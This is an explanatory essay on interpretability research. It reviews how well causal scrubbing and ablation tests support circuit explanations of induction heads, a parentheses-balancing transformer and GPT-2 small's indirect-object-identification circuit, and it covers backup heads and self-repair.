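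The textbook account includes three claims about what the induction heads use. To test the first, the researchers kept the real token embeddings in the input to the heads' values but replaced the first-layer heads' outputs there with outputs from an unrelated text.

- The values depend only on the embedding of the token that the head attends to. This recovered 90% of the loss.
- The keys depend only on the previous-token head, and only on what it copies from the token just before. This recovered 79%.
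- The queries depend only on the embedding of the current token. This recovered 51%.

With all three restrictions applied at once, the model recovered 35% of the 0.053 difference in loss. Its loss was about 0.194 (0.213 − 0.35 × 0.053), closer to the loss with no working induction heads than to the intact model's loss.

The joint score is close to the product of the three separate scores (0.90 × 0.79 × 0.51 ≈ 0.36), and the same is true of each refinement below. This is roughly what we would expect if a head needs to find the right position and copy the right token. Testing the steps of a mechanism separately can therefore make the whole explanation look much better than it is.

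The result didn't surprise specialists. When the researchers described the experiment to some of the people who wrote "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" and asked them to guess the score, their guesses were roughly right.

### What the refinements added

The researchers then changed the hypothesis five times. The losses in the last column are conversions from the joint scores.

| Hypothesis | Queries | Keys | Values | All together | Loss |
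|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% | 0.194 |
| Add typical attention of first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% | 0.180 |
| Add the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% | 0.173 |
| Leave four first-layer heads intact | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% | 0.165 |
| Specify what three of those heads do | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% | 0.167 |
| Add exceptions to previous-token attention | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% | 0.166 |

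The first change starts from the fact that many first-layer heads attend partly to the current token itself. Let W_h be the W_OV matrix of first-layer head h, and a_h its average attention to the current token. Leaving out a rescaling step, the information about token t that reaches the second layer is roughly

e(t) + Σ_h a_h e(t) W_h

The textbook account includes only e(t), but the induction heads were trained with the whole sum, so their queries and values probably use all of it. When the test replaces the second term with its value for an unrelated token, the heads receive a mixture of two tokens. The researchers therefore let the real tokens through the first-layer heads, including heads that attend partly to the previous token, but took the attention weights from another text, so that only the heads' typical attention could contribute to the score. The joint score rose from 35% to 62%.

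The next change allowed the queries and keys to use the current token and the two before it, which raised the score to 76%. The earlier tokens give a head better evidence of a real match than the current token alone. In the Harry Potter passage, for example, a second mention of "Dursleys" repeats "D" as well as "urs".

The researchers then noticed that three first-layer heads attend to every copy of the current token. At the word "Democratic", for example, one of them also attends to each earlier "Democratic". All the copies have the same embedding, so the head's output is the same as if it had attended only to the current token. The earlier tests had garbled this output by using attention weights from another text, which point to the wrong positions. When the researchers stopped interfering with these three heads and the previous-token head wherever they feed the induction heads' queries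 and keys, the score rose to 91%.

That is the highest score in the table, but the hypothesis behind it explains less than the ones that follow. It leaves half of the first layer's heads intact, which implies that they do something useful but doesn't specify what. The researchers therefore replaced it with a more specific hypothesis, in which the three heads affect the queries as if they attended only to the current token, and the earlier restrictions apply again to the keys. The score fell to 86%, but the more specific explanation is probably worth the drop.

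The final change deals with irregularities in the previous-token head. In this model, a curly apostrophe is two tokens, and at the "ve" of "I've" the head skips both and attends to "I". It also behaves unusually after quotation marks, after "a" or "an", and when the current token is "to" or a full stop. The researchers sorted positions into typical and atypical on this basis, and took the head's attention only from a text with the same type at that position. This brought the joint score to 89%. The rule is crude because it treats several different irregularities as one, and the researchers say the hypothesis is clearly somewhat wrong.

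The refined account is still recognisably induction, since the heads find an earlier match and copy what came next. The textbook version is missing mainly some surrounding context and extra routes for information it already includes.

Most of these hypotheses describe where the heads get their information but little of what they compute from it. For example, the hypothesis that a query depends on the last three tokens doesn't explain how the head weighs a match on one token against a match on two. And because the rest of the model always processed the real text, even a score of 100% would apply only to what these two heads contribute.

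The scores also depend on which tokens are counted and how their errors are combined. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) tested similar claims on a model of the same design, using every token in 100,000 passages. It measured the absolute change in loss on each token, so improvements on some tokens couldn't offset damage on others. The initial claims scored 64.1% for values, 53.3% for keys and 48.7% for queries, but only 28.2% when tested together. Letting the first-layer heads process the current token (and the previous one, for keys) raised the joint score to 48.6%. The score for keys hardly improved, which suggests that the heads also use information from further back.

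### How a weak explanation can score well

Redwood Research also tested an account of a three-layer transformer that classifies strings of up to 40 parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. The model classifies 99.99% of random strings correctly, with a loss of 0.0003. The researchers believed that it makes two checks. The first is that the string starts with an open parenthesis and contains equal numbers of both kinds. The second is that the open parentheses never outnumber the closed ones when the string is read from right to left.

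A broad hypothesis about which heads deliver the result of each check recovered 93% of the loss. More specific claims about how the heads compute the two checks recovered 88% and 84%, and the combination recovered 72%, with a loss of 1.22. The baseline was a loss of 4.30, from pairing the model's outputs with randomly shuffled labels.

In a later comment, the researchers acknowledged that this is worse than a constant guess. About 26% of the strings are balanced, so somebody who gave every string a 26% chance of being balanced would have a loss of

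−0.26 ln 0.26 − 0.74 ln 0.74 ≈ 0.57

This guess would score about 87% on the loss-recovered scale, although it uses no information about the string or the model.

The 72% score is high because of the baseline used. The model is so confident that shuffling the labels produces a very large loss, and almost anything looks good in comparison. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues warn about this and suggest using the loss of a uniform guess, or of a guess based on how common each answer is. With a baseline loss of 0.57, the score would fall to about −113%.

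The explanation still has some value, since the scrubbed model classifies 82% of the strings correctly, compared with 74% for always answering "unbalanced". Its loss is high largely because it still assigns high probability to its wrong answers, and the researchers expect that rescaling its outputs would make it much better than a constant guess.

Lawrence Chan, one of the method's authors, makes a related point about language models. Suppose that random guessing has a loss of 10 nats, the full model 2.1 and the explanation 2.6. The loss recovered is

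(10 − 2.6) / (10 − 2.1) ≈ 93.7%

A model a hundred or a thousand times smaller might also have a loss of 2.6 nats, so this account could be much less complete than it sounds. If researchers want to explain an ability that only the most capable models have, that ability's entire effect on the loss could be within the missing 0.5 nats.

The induction experiment avoids this problem by using a narrow baseline, which removes the real input only from the two induction heads. Measured against a random-guess loss of 10 nats, the textbook account would score 99.7% instead of 35%, but removing the induction heads' contribution altogether would score 99.5%, so we would learn little about induction from either score.

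### False hypotheses that pass

*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* tests the method on small programs whose workings are known. Some results are encouraging. One program adds four digits in a fixed order, and the study compared 24 hypotheses about that order. The correct order and its equivalents had a scrubbed loss of about zero, and the loss rose with the number of intermediate sums a hypothesis got wrong.

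But *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* also describes false hypotheses with perfect scores. In one case, a program should add up a list of numbers whose last entry is either +1 or −1, but its answer is always 2 too high. The false hypothesis is that the program ignores the last entry, so the test replaces that entry with +1 or −1 at random. Half of the time, the entry stays the same and the error is still 2. In a quarter of cases, the change cancels the program's mistake and the error falls to 0, and in the remaining quarter the error rises to 4. The average error is still 2, so the hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss.

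Errors are more likely to cancel when the model itself performs badly, because the swaps can then correct some of its mistakes. Looking at each example separately would reveal this cancellation, as would the absolute differences that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues use.

Correlated features cause another kind of false pass. Redwood Research points out that if two features nearly always occur together in the data, the test can't show which one a component detects. This happened with the parentheses model, where the researchers first tested the claim that two heads check only for equal numbers of open and closed parentheses. They recovered 88% of the loss, a score that didn't clearly show the claim was wrong. Adding the check for an open parenthesis at the start raised the score to 93%.

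A hypothesis can also score better by leaving something out. Some components suppress a heuristic in situations where it would give the wrong answer. If the data contain only situations where the heuristic works, these components only raise the loss, so scrubbing them lowers it. That improvement can hide a gap elsewhere in the explanation.

The parentheses experiments contain a less obvious example. A hypothesis about what one head reads at each position recovered 77% of the loss. The researchers then made it more specific by splitting that input into several terms. A more specific hypothesis allows more swaps and should normally score lower, but the score rose to 84% because drawing the terms from different strings diluted misleading signals that were present when they all came from the same string. The researchers concluded that the improvement was unjustified.

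As a remedy, they suggest letting an adversary add details to a hypothesis and seeing whether the score changes much. If it does, the original hypothesis omitted something important. They hadn't worked out how to do this when the adversary's description of the model is incompatible with the original one.

### Whether the test is too strict

The opposite complaint is that causal scrubbing rejects explanations that are roughly right. It makes all the permitted swaps at once, so small errors can add up. In the parentheses model, one head signals "unbalanced" if it detects a problem at any position, and the test draws its input at each position from a different string. Suppose each draw has a 2% chance of causing a false alarm. A string of 40 parentheses would then avoid false alarms only about 45% of the time (0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 0.45), even though the hypothesis holds for 98% of the individual inputs.

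The test also allows a swap only if the two inputs have exactly the same value of a feature, even when the feature varies continuously and a sensible hypothesis might predict that similar values are interchangeable. And it can use only the inputs in the dataset. If a hypothesis predicts that two texts with the same names in the same three positions are interchangeable, the dataset may not contain a second such text to test it.

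One commenter on the original post worried that the method "sets the bar too high" for what counts as a circuit. A reply to *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* rejects this, arguing that a hypothesis predicts that the swaps it permits won't change average performance, so a large change means the hypothesis is false in some respect. This seems right, but a false hypothesis can still be useful. The 35% score refutes the claim that induction heads use only the textbook paths, but those paths may still matter.

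Another commenter reports that the account of modular addition held up quite well under a similar test. The record is worse for language models. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), from OpenAI, describes models trained to have unusually simple circuits, and says that even these circuits aren't fully faithful by the standards of causal scrubbing. In early results, one of the method's two conditions was already much harder to satisfy than a mean-ablation test.

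Buck Shlegeris, another of the method's authors, considers negative results the work's main contribution, and says they helped persuade Redwood Research to stop working on interpretability a few months later. In his view, nobody has produced a very faithful explanation of a model that isn't a toy. He also thinks few researchers adopted the method, partly because it makes their explanations look bad. However, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes causal scrubbing as one of two popular approaches to validating circuits, and says that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80% of the variance in a behaviour.

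Nobody has established what score is high enough. A few months after publication, one author wrote that their biggest regret was having thought they knew how to interpret the numbers. They proposed judging an explanation by its uses, such as helping to find inputs on which the model fails. For induction heads, that would mean testing whether the 89% account predicts mistakes that the textbook account misses. The irregular attention around apostrophes and articles would be a natural place to look for them.

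## How GPT-2 small picks the right name, and how much of it the circuit reproduces

GPT-2 small has MLPs and six times as many layers as the model in the induction experiment, so tracing a behaviour through it from input to output is much harder. Wang and colleagues explain its performance on indirect object identification with 26 of its 144 heads. On their main test, these heads reproduce 87% of the model's score. Other reasonable tests give anything from below 0% to above 100%.

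### What the model does on this task

After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should rank "Mary" (the indirect object) above "John" (the subject). GPT-2 small ranks the correct name higher in 99.3% of 100,000 sentences of this kind. The mean logit difference is 3.56, so the correct name is typically about 35 times as likely as the wrong one.

The model gives the correct name an average probability of only 49%. The wrong name is much less likely, so most of the remaining probability must go to other words, such as "the" or "her". The circuit is an account of why the model gives "Mary" a higher probability than "John", and it doesn't explain why the model predicts a name at all.

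Wang and colleagues ablate a head by replacing its output with its average over sentences that use the same template but three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Sarah gave a drink to". This average keeps the grammar of the sentence and the information that a name could come next, but removes the information that one name occurs twice. Averaging over the original sentences would have kept the information about the repetition.

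### From the repeated name to the answer

A person could solve the task by listing the names, crossing out the one that appears twice, and giving the one that remains. Wang and colleagues claim that the heads do roughly this, in three stages:

1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and write its position into the residual stream. Previous-token and induction heads do the same job by a longer route. A previous-token head copies information about the first "John" to the next word, "went", and an induction head at the second "John" then attends to "went".
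2. At the final word, "to", S-inhibition heads (S for subject) attend to the second "John" and copy over what the earlier heads wrote there. This changes the queries of the name movers, so that they attend less to "John".
3. The name movers, also at "to", attend to "Mary" and raise its logit.

Two negative name movers also attend to "Mary" but lower its logit. Wang and colleagues speculate that this helps the model hedge, which would reduce its loss when the other heads strongly favor the wrong name.

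| Class | Heads | Active at | Attends mainly to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | 3 | second "John" | first "John" |
| Previous-token | 2 | "went" | first "John" |
| Induction | 4 | second "John" | "went" |
| S-inhibition | 4 | "to" | second "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | "to" | "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 2 | "to" | "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 8 | "to" | varies |

The backup name movers matter mainly when the regular ones are missing. One duplicate-token head and two induction heads have blurrier attention patterns than their names suggest, and Wang and colleagues call them "fuzzy".

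The researchers found the circuit by working backwards from the output, using a technique they call path patching. They replaced one head's output at a time with its output on the three-name sentence, but only along routes that reach the logits without passing through another head. A large fall in the logit difference meant that the head supports the answer directly. This identified the three name movers, heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer first, then head, both counted from zero). They then looked for heads that affect the name movers' queries, then for heads that affect the S-inhibition heads' values, and so on back to the early layers.

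The evidence for what each head does is strongest near the output. Name movers put 59% of their attention on the correct name on average. The more a name mover attends to a name, the more it raises that name's logit (correlation above 0.81). Wang and colleagues calculated what each head would write if it attended fully to a given name. For all three name movers, that name was among the five highest logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The negative name movers score 98% on the same test when the sign of their output is reversed.

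### Where the name was and which name it was

S-inhibition heads could steer the name movers away from "John" by passing on the identity of the repeated name, which Wang and colleagues call the token signal, or the location of its first occurrence, the position signal. To separate the two, the researchers ran the model on altered sentences and inserted the S-inhibition heads' outputs from those runs into the run on the original sentence.

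Outputs from "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Tom gave a drink to" keep the position signal correct, because the second name is still the repeated one, but their token signal is about an unrelated name. Outputs from "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" carry the correct token signal, but their position signal points to where "Mary" stands in the original prompt. The table shows the logit difference for each combination.

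| | Position signal correct | Position signal inverted |
|---|---|---|
| Token signal correct | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Token signal about an unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Token signal inverted | 1.77 | −3.16 |

A simple sum fits these results well:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 *p* + 0.99 *t*

Here *p* is 1 if the position signal is correct and −1 if it is inverted, while *t* is 1, 0 or −1 for a correct, unrelated or inverted token signal. Position has more than twice the effect of the name's identity, so when the position signal is inverted, the model gives "John" the higher logit even if the token signal is correct. The average error is 7% of the original logit difference.

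The position signal seems to come from the duplicate-token and induction heads. Making these heads' outputs carry the wrong position lowers the logit difference at least 88% as much as doing the same to the S-inhibition heads, while changing only the names has less than 8% of the effect. The token signal must come from elsewhere, presumably from the second "John", which the S-inhibition heads attend to directly.

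This account is more specific than a list of important heads, and it predicts something a person might not guess, that the model mostly tracks the repeated name's position. The position seems to be relative, since adding text at the start of the sentence leaves the logit difference almost unchanged at 3.57. Wang and colleagues couldn't determine exactly how the heads encode it.

### What 87% means

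When Wang and colleagues mean-ablated every head outside the circuit, the logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit retained 87% of the original difference. The correct name went from about 35 times as likely as the wrong one to about 22 times. The test is fairly demanding about attention, because each head can operate only at its assigned positions, which make up 1.1% of all combinations of head and position, but it leaves every MLP in place.

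The circuit also passes the minimality test, which requires that removing each head changes the circuit's performance once some set of other heads has been removed, but the size of the change varies greatly. With the other two duplicate-token heads removed, removing head 0.1 lowers the circuit's logit difference from 1.90 to 0.60, a drop equal to 37% of the full model's score. For two of the backup heads, the largest drop the researchers report is from 0.45 to 0.41, or about 1% of the full model's score.

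These scores show that every head has some effect, but not that the model relies on each one in normal operation. For each head, the researchers could choose which other heads to remove first to make it look important, and the score measures only the size of the change, not its direction. Name mover 9.6 passes because removing it after the other two name movers *raises* the logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11.

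A simpler circuit is a bigger problem for the 87% figure. Wang and colleagues built a naive version with only 13 heads, which leaves out the backup and negative name movers and the fuzzy heads. Its shortfall is 0.1, so it reproduces about 97% of the score with half as many heads. Yet it is plainly less complete: when the researchers remove random sets of heads or whole classes from both the circuit and the model, the model does much better than the circuit. (The full circuit does better here, though it fails under a more adversarial search.)

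The naive circuit probably scores so well because it omits both heads that raise the logit difference and heads that lower it, and these omissions offset each other. Removing the two negative name movers from the full circuit raises its logit difference to 4.07, above the intact model's. A circuit can therefore match the model's logit difference more closely by leaving out components that lower it, and someone choosing between the two circuits on faithfulness alone would pick the worse explanation.

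### What the explanation leaves out

The circuit's biggest gap is the MLPs. Removing any single MLP after the first has little effect, but removing all of them lowers the logit difference to −1.1, which means the model gives the wrong name a higher logit. Removing only the first has a similar effect. So the model needs its MLPs, and several of the later ones can probably compensate when one is removed.

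Wang and colleagues also say they don't understand the layer norms (steps that rescale the residual stream before each component reads it) or the attention patterns of the S-inhibition heads. These heads have to attend to the second "John" for the mechanism to work, but the paper doesn't explain how they come to do so. It traces this attention only as far as some early heads that influence it through the keys.

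The explanation of the early heads also has gaps. The main evidence for the duplicate-token heads is that they attend to earlier copies of a token, both in these sentences and in random text. The researchers didn't check in the weights that these heads match identical tokens or copy positional information. They also didn't work out how an induction head, which normally promotes the token it attends to, produces a position signal.

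### Causal scrubbing gives a much lower score

Alexandre Variengien, one of the circuit's discoverers, later tested it with causal scrubbing. He ran the paths in the circuit on the correct sentence and everything else on a sentence with the same template but random names.

His first experiment placed no restrictions on the MLPs along any path, as in the original study. The circuit recovered 50% of the logit difference, with a standard deviation of 57 percentage points. A second, stricter version allowed only direct connections between the circuit's heads, though the inputs to several classes of heads could still depend on the sentence in any way. That version recovered 22%, with a standard deviation of 64 points.

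Variengien gives two reasons for the fall from 87%. First, resample ablation is more destructive than mean ablation here, because it inserts information about specific wrong names. Second, the original faithfulness test selects whole heads, so the output of an induction head in the circuit reaches every later head, including name movers that supposedly receive it only through the S-inhibition heads. Causal scrubbing blocks these direct connections because it selects paths instead.

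Variengien used 100 samples, so the averages have a standard error of roughly 6 percentage points, and the noise is mostly variation between runs. If the scores were normally distributed, the scrubbed model would prefer the wrong name in about a fifth of cases in the first experiment and over a third in the second, compared with 0.7% for the intact model. He concluded that the explanation was worse than he had thought, but that the results didn't seriously undermine the paper's claims. His best guess is that the circuit is one of the best small sets of paths for describing the behaviour, and that many other paths also matter but nobody can describe them briefly.

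In other words, the account would be a good summary of a mechanism that has no short complete description. This seems the most plausible reading of the evidence, although 22% is low enough that "summary" may be too generous a word for the direct connections alone.

### The average and the individual prompt

Wang and colleagues' faithfulness score compares averages, so errors on individual prompts can cancel out. The circuit does considerably worse if we average the size of the gap on each prompt instead, so one objection is that it is overfitted to the original metric. Miller and colleagues found that the percentage recovered can vary by up to 50 percentage points across the middle half of prompts, and that a few outliers reach tens of thousands of percent, presumably because the intact model's logit difference is close to zero there.

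Defenders of the average reply that an explanation of good performance needn't explain noise. Even a randomly initialised model produces different outputs for different prompts, and reproducing them all would require a lot of detail about a model that does nothing interesting. If the question is how GPT-2 small usually gets the answer right, the average may be the appropriate target.

This reply works only for variation that is noise, and some of it isn't. The templates come in two orders. In ABBA sentences, such as the one about Mary and John, the correct name comes first, while in BABA sentences ("When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to") it comes second. Miller and colleagues found that the circuit consistently recovers more of the logit difference on BABA sentences. Variengien also suspects that different names trigger different structures inside the model. Predicting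 the model's mistakes also requires an explanation that works on individual prompts, because the model is nearly always right and an average mostly reflects its correct answers.

### How the method of testing changes the score

Even for the average, the 87% depends on several choices that had little to do with the circuit. Miller and colleagues varied them one at a time:

- Wang and colleagues describe connections between heads but ablate whole heads. Ablating individual connections instead gives substantially higher scores.
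- Resample ablation gives lower scores than mean ablation.
- Letting the circuit's heads operate at every position, and ablating the others everywhere, also gives lower scores than distinguishing between positions.
- Computing the averages from a larger set of three-name sentences raises the score. The original study used about seven per template.

Some combinations put the circuit above 100% and others below 0%. The version that best matches the published hypothesis ablates connections and distinguishes between positions, and its median is well over 100%. As with the naive circuit, this isn't a better result than 87%.

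The percentage also depends on whether you average over prompts before or after dividing. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's average gives 100%. Calculating the percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives (75% + 200%)/2, or 137.5%. Wang and colleagues used the first method, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores for the IOI circuit with the second.

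Li and Janson argue in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* that the usual ablations make circuits look worse than they are. Ablating a head removes the information it provides, but the replacement output can also disrupt later components, for example by favoring a different name. To reduce this disruption, they replace each ablated output with the constant that keeps the model's predictions closest to the original's. For the median component on the IOI task, this "optimal ablation" does 33% as much damage as mean ablation and 18% as much as resample ablation.

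The choice of ablation method changes how well the manual circuit compares with alternatives. With mean, resample or counterfactual ablation (which uses the same sentence with different names), an automated search finds smaller circuits whose predictions differ from the model's by 84 to 85% less than the manual circuit's do. With optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size improves on the manual one by only 29%. Li and Janson take this as a sign that disruption from the ablated parts was lowering the manual circuit's score under the older methods.

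That is a reasonable defence of the circuit. A trained constant can't carry information about a particular sentence, but it could still produce some of the circuit's effect on the output, for instance by making names more likely in general. This matters because Li and Janson compare the whole distribution over next tokens, whereas Wang and colleagues tried to explain only the preference for one name over the other.

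### Statistical tests of the circuit

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) uses three strict tests instead of a single percentage, and the IOI circuit fails all three.

The equivalence test checks whether the circuit and the full model outperform each other about equally often on individual prompts. In the independence test, the researchers remove the circuit and check whether the remaining network's scores have any statistical relationship to the full model's. In the minimality test, they check for unnecessary connections. They add a random path to the circuit, then remove a connection from that path to measure how much an irrelevant connection affects the result. If removing one of the circuit's own connections has no more effect than that, the connection probably isn't needed.

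Two circuits that the researchers had compiled into small transformers pass all three tests, so it is possible to pass them. An induction circuit passes independence and minimality but fails equivalence. Failing the tests can mean very little in practice, though. A circuit that scored 0.01 below the model on every prompt would fail the equivalence test because it would never outscore the model, and we know that the IOI circuit scores below the model on average. Shi and colleagues say that the circuits from trained models are far from random subnetworks.

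The minimality result is more informative because it seems to conflict with Wang and colleagues' own, although the two are compatible. Wang and colleagues tested whether each head is needed, while this result concerns the connections between heads, and a head can be useful even if several of its listed connections do nothing.

### How large the circuit becomes at higher targets

Researchers can also set a target score and measure how much of the network is needed to reach it. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) did this with a copy of GPT-2 small that, after another billion tokens of ordinary training, still ranked the names correctly 99.6% of the time. The method ranks all 32,491 connections by estimated importance, keeps the highest-ranked ones, and replaces the values of the rest with those from a sentence with the two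 names swapped.

| Required faithfulness | Connections kept | Share of all connections |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1.6% |
| 80% | 1,000 | 3.1% |
| 85% | 1,000 | 3.1% |
| 90% | 4,000 | 12% |
| 95% | 16,000 | 49% |

The tested sizes roughly double at each step, so the number of connections needed for 95% is between 8,000 and 16,000. Even so, reaching 95% takes at least eight times as many connections as reaching 85%. This fits Variengien's guess about a long tail of paths. It also means a circuit small enough to draw as a diagram may reach only about 85% faithfulness.

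The exact numbers are only a rough guide. They come from a single-author preprint, and a ranking based on estimates can include many useless connections before it reaches the next useful one. Better searches find smaller circuits. Li and Janson's method found one with 385 connections, 52% fewer than the smallest comparably accurate circuit from an older method. The size also depends on the weights. Elimadi trained another copy of the model to withstand small disturbances to its token embeddings. That copy performed the task about as well and reached 95% with 2,000 connections.

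### Whether different prompts use different circuits

All of this assumes that there is one IOI circuit. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) instead trace a separate circuit for each prompt. Their method identifies which parts of earlier components' outputs, called signals, caused a head to attend where it did. On the IOI task, the average circuit in GPT-2 small has 85 nodes and 154 connections.

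Franco and colleagues grouped these circuits by similarity and found two clearly separate clusters, one for ABBA sentences and one for BABA. The 15 wordings made no clear difference to the grouping. The two clusters share many signals, but the signals that name mover 9.9 receives are very different between them and even point in partly opposite directions.

In a typical BABA example, "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" with a signal that an automated labelling system describes as "second item in a parallel pair". Head 8.6, an S-inhibition head, writes a matching signal at "to", and head 9.9 then attends to "Kelly". In ABBA sentences the correct name comes first in the pair, so a signal for the second item would mark the wrong name. The signals in those sentences have vaguer labels related to repetition and sentence structure. Franco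 and colleagues conclude that the model uses different mechanisms to identify the correct name in the two orders.

The position signal may explain part of this too. Wang and colleagues had already shown that the S-inhibition heads carry information about where the repeated name was. Swapping the order of the names inverts that signal, so we should expect head 9.9 to receive opposite inputs in the two cases even if the underlying algorithm is the same. With only two names, "attend to the second" and "avoid the first" also give the same answer. We can't tell from the labels whether the algorithm differs, because one language model wrote them and another judged them, and 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small passed the test for having a meaningful description.

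A more general reason for caution is that circuits that look different may share a mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five Pythia models, using common tokens for some circuits and rare tokens for others. The circuits looked different, but connections that appeared only in the circuits for one group of tokens also helped with the others. In the four larger models, a core shared by most of the groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Even repeated searches with tokens of the same frequency produced different circuits. The same tests can detect separate mechanisms, as they did in small models trained to follow two separate rules.

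Bayat Makou and colleagues didn't test the IOI task. Franco and colleagues compare the content of the signals as well as the list of connections, which is better evidence of a real difference than the connections alone. But finding one circuit in GPT-2 small doesn't rule out others, and two different circuits could implement the same algorithm. A more direct test would be to run the circuit from ABBA sentences on BABA sentences and check whether it still scores the right name above the other one.

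## Backup heads and what they show about completeness

The three name mover heads write the correct name to GPT-2 small's output. When Wang and colleagues removed all three, the logit difference on the IOI task fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. Without these backups, the removal ought to have ruined the model's performance on the task.

Backup heads make it harder to use ablation to find out which parts of a model matter. Judged by the 5% drop, the heads that write the answer look almost irrelevant. It is also unclear whether a head that matters mainly when other heads are ablated belongs in an explanation of how the model normally works.

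### The eight backups

Wang and colleagues removed the name movers to check whether they had missed any similar heads. Performance dropped only a little, so they searched again for heads that directly affect the output, this time in the damaged model. Heads that had previously helped only slightly were now the main contributors. Some were S-inhibition heads, which were already in the circuit. From the rest, the researchers kept the eight with an effect above 2%, a cut-off they describe as arbitrary, and called them backup name movers.

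Only half of these heads resemble name movers before the knockout:

- Heads 9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10 attend to names and copy them much as the regular name movers do.
- Heads 10.2 and 11.9 attend equally to "Mary" and the first "John", and promote both.
- Head 11.2 attends more to the first "John" and promotes that name, which is the wrong answer.
- Head 9.7 attends to the second "John". The main text of the paper describes it as copying this name, but an appendix says that it writes negatively.

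Wang and colleagues didn't investigate this variety in depth, and they say the exact choice of backups makes little difference to how the circuit behaves. Removing the name movers also changed the two negative name movers. They pushed the output away from the correct answer less strongly, and one of them, head 10.7, even began to push toward it.

### How the circuit did on the completeness tests

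A complete circuit should behave like the full model no matter which of the circuit's heads we remove from both. Wang and colleagues tested this by removing ten random subsets of heads, each class of heads in turn, and subsets found by a greedy search for the largest difference between the circuit and the model. The search builds a subset one head at a time, each time drawing ten random heads from the circuit and adding the one that appears to increase the difference most.

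The circuit and the model stayed close for all the random subsets and all the classes. The result for classes is less reassuring than it looks because the researchers had discovered the backups by removing the name movers, and had then added them to the circuit. The circuit was therefore partly built to pass this test.

The greedy search found subsets with incompleteness scores of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference of 3.56. (The match with the circuit's 87% faithfulness score is a coincidence.) A gap this large could arise if the model kept most of its preference for the right name while the circuit lost nearly all of it. The naive circuit, which has half as many heads and no backups, had similarly large gaps under the same search. Adding the 13 extra heads therefore fixed the failures the researchers knew about but did not noticeably improve the circuit's worst case.

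The subsets have no clear meaning. One contains two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head. Another contains a negative name mover, an induction head and both previous-token heads. Removing these combinations may trigger further compensation that nobody has traced, as removing the name movers did. The circuit is also already running with most of the model's heads ablated, so removing several more could disrupt it in ways that have little to do with missing backups.

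### Self-repair outside the IOI task

Wang and colleagues asked whether the same thing happens beyond their special case. *The Hydra Effect* reports that it does in a 7-billion-parameter model completing factual statements, such as which sport an athlete plays. In its examples, ablating one attention layer made a later attention layer contribute more to the answer, while most other attention layers hardly changed. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the model's top answer, also lowered it less after the ablation.

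Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested single heads on ordinary text. They first measured a head's direct effect, which is how much its output raises the logit of the correct next token without any help from later components. They then ablated the head and defined

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

Suppose a head's direct effect is 0.5. If ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

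Many heads in the later layers of several model families show self-repair by this measure, but it is usually partial and very noisy. For the same head, the compensation can be almost zero on one token and larger than the head's original effect on another, so removing the head improves the prediction on the second token. The IOI result, where the model recovers nearly everything on average, may therefore be an unusually clean case.

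### What causes it

Wang and colleagues guessed that dropout was responsible for the backup heads. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training, which could train it to work when parts are missing. But *The Hydra Effect* reports self-repair in a model trained without dropout, so self-repair doesn't always require it. Dropout might still have strengthened the backups in GPT-2 small. Training two otherwise identical models, one with dropout and one without, would test this.

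There is better evidence about how self-repair works once a model has been trained. One mechanism is layer norm, which divides the residual stream by a number S proportional to its length before the model computes the logits. If a head's output points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream, ablating the head makes the stream shorter. The model then divides by a smaller number, S′, which amplifies everything that remains. For a head with no later components to respond to it, Rushing and Nanda derive

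Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

where DE is the direct effect. As an invented example, take a logit of 15, a head whose removal changes the direct effect by −0.5, and a ratio S/S′ of 1.02. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. More than half of the loss has disappeared even though no other head or neuron reacted.

Rushing and Nanda looked at the tokens where one head in a small Pythia model had its largest direct effect. The ratio was above 1 on 91% of these tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. They estimate that rescaling accounts for possibly 30% of self-repair of direct effects. Some of the rest comes from a few MLP neurons, which differ from prompt to prompt.

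Another mechanism is copy suppression, which McDougall, Conmy and colleagues identified in the negative name mover 10.7 (*Copy Suppression*, 2023). After "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of GPT-2 small predict "love", presumably because the word has just appeared. Head 10.7 attends to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely.

Suppressing tokens that the model was already predicting seems to be the head's main function on general text as well as in IOI sentences. McDougall and colleagues calculated from the weights that, for 85% of the tokens in the vocabulary, attending to a token makes it one of the ten that the head suppresses most. When they deleted everything the head does except this suppression, it kept 76.9% of its direct effect on the model's output probabilities, measured against a baseline that replaces the effect with its average. This is an unusually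 thorough account of one component, though it doesn't explain exactly when the head activates or how strongly.

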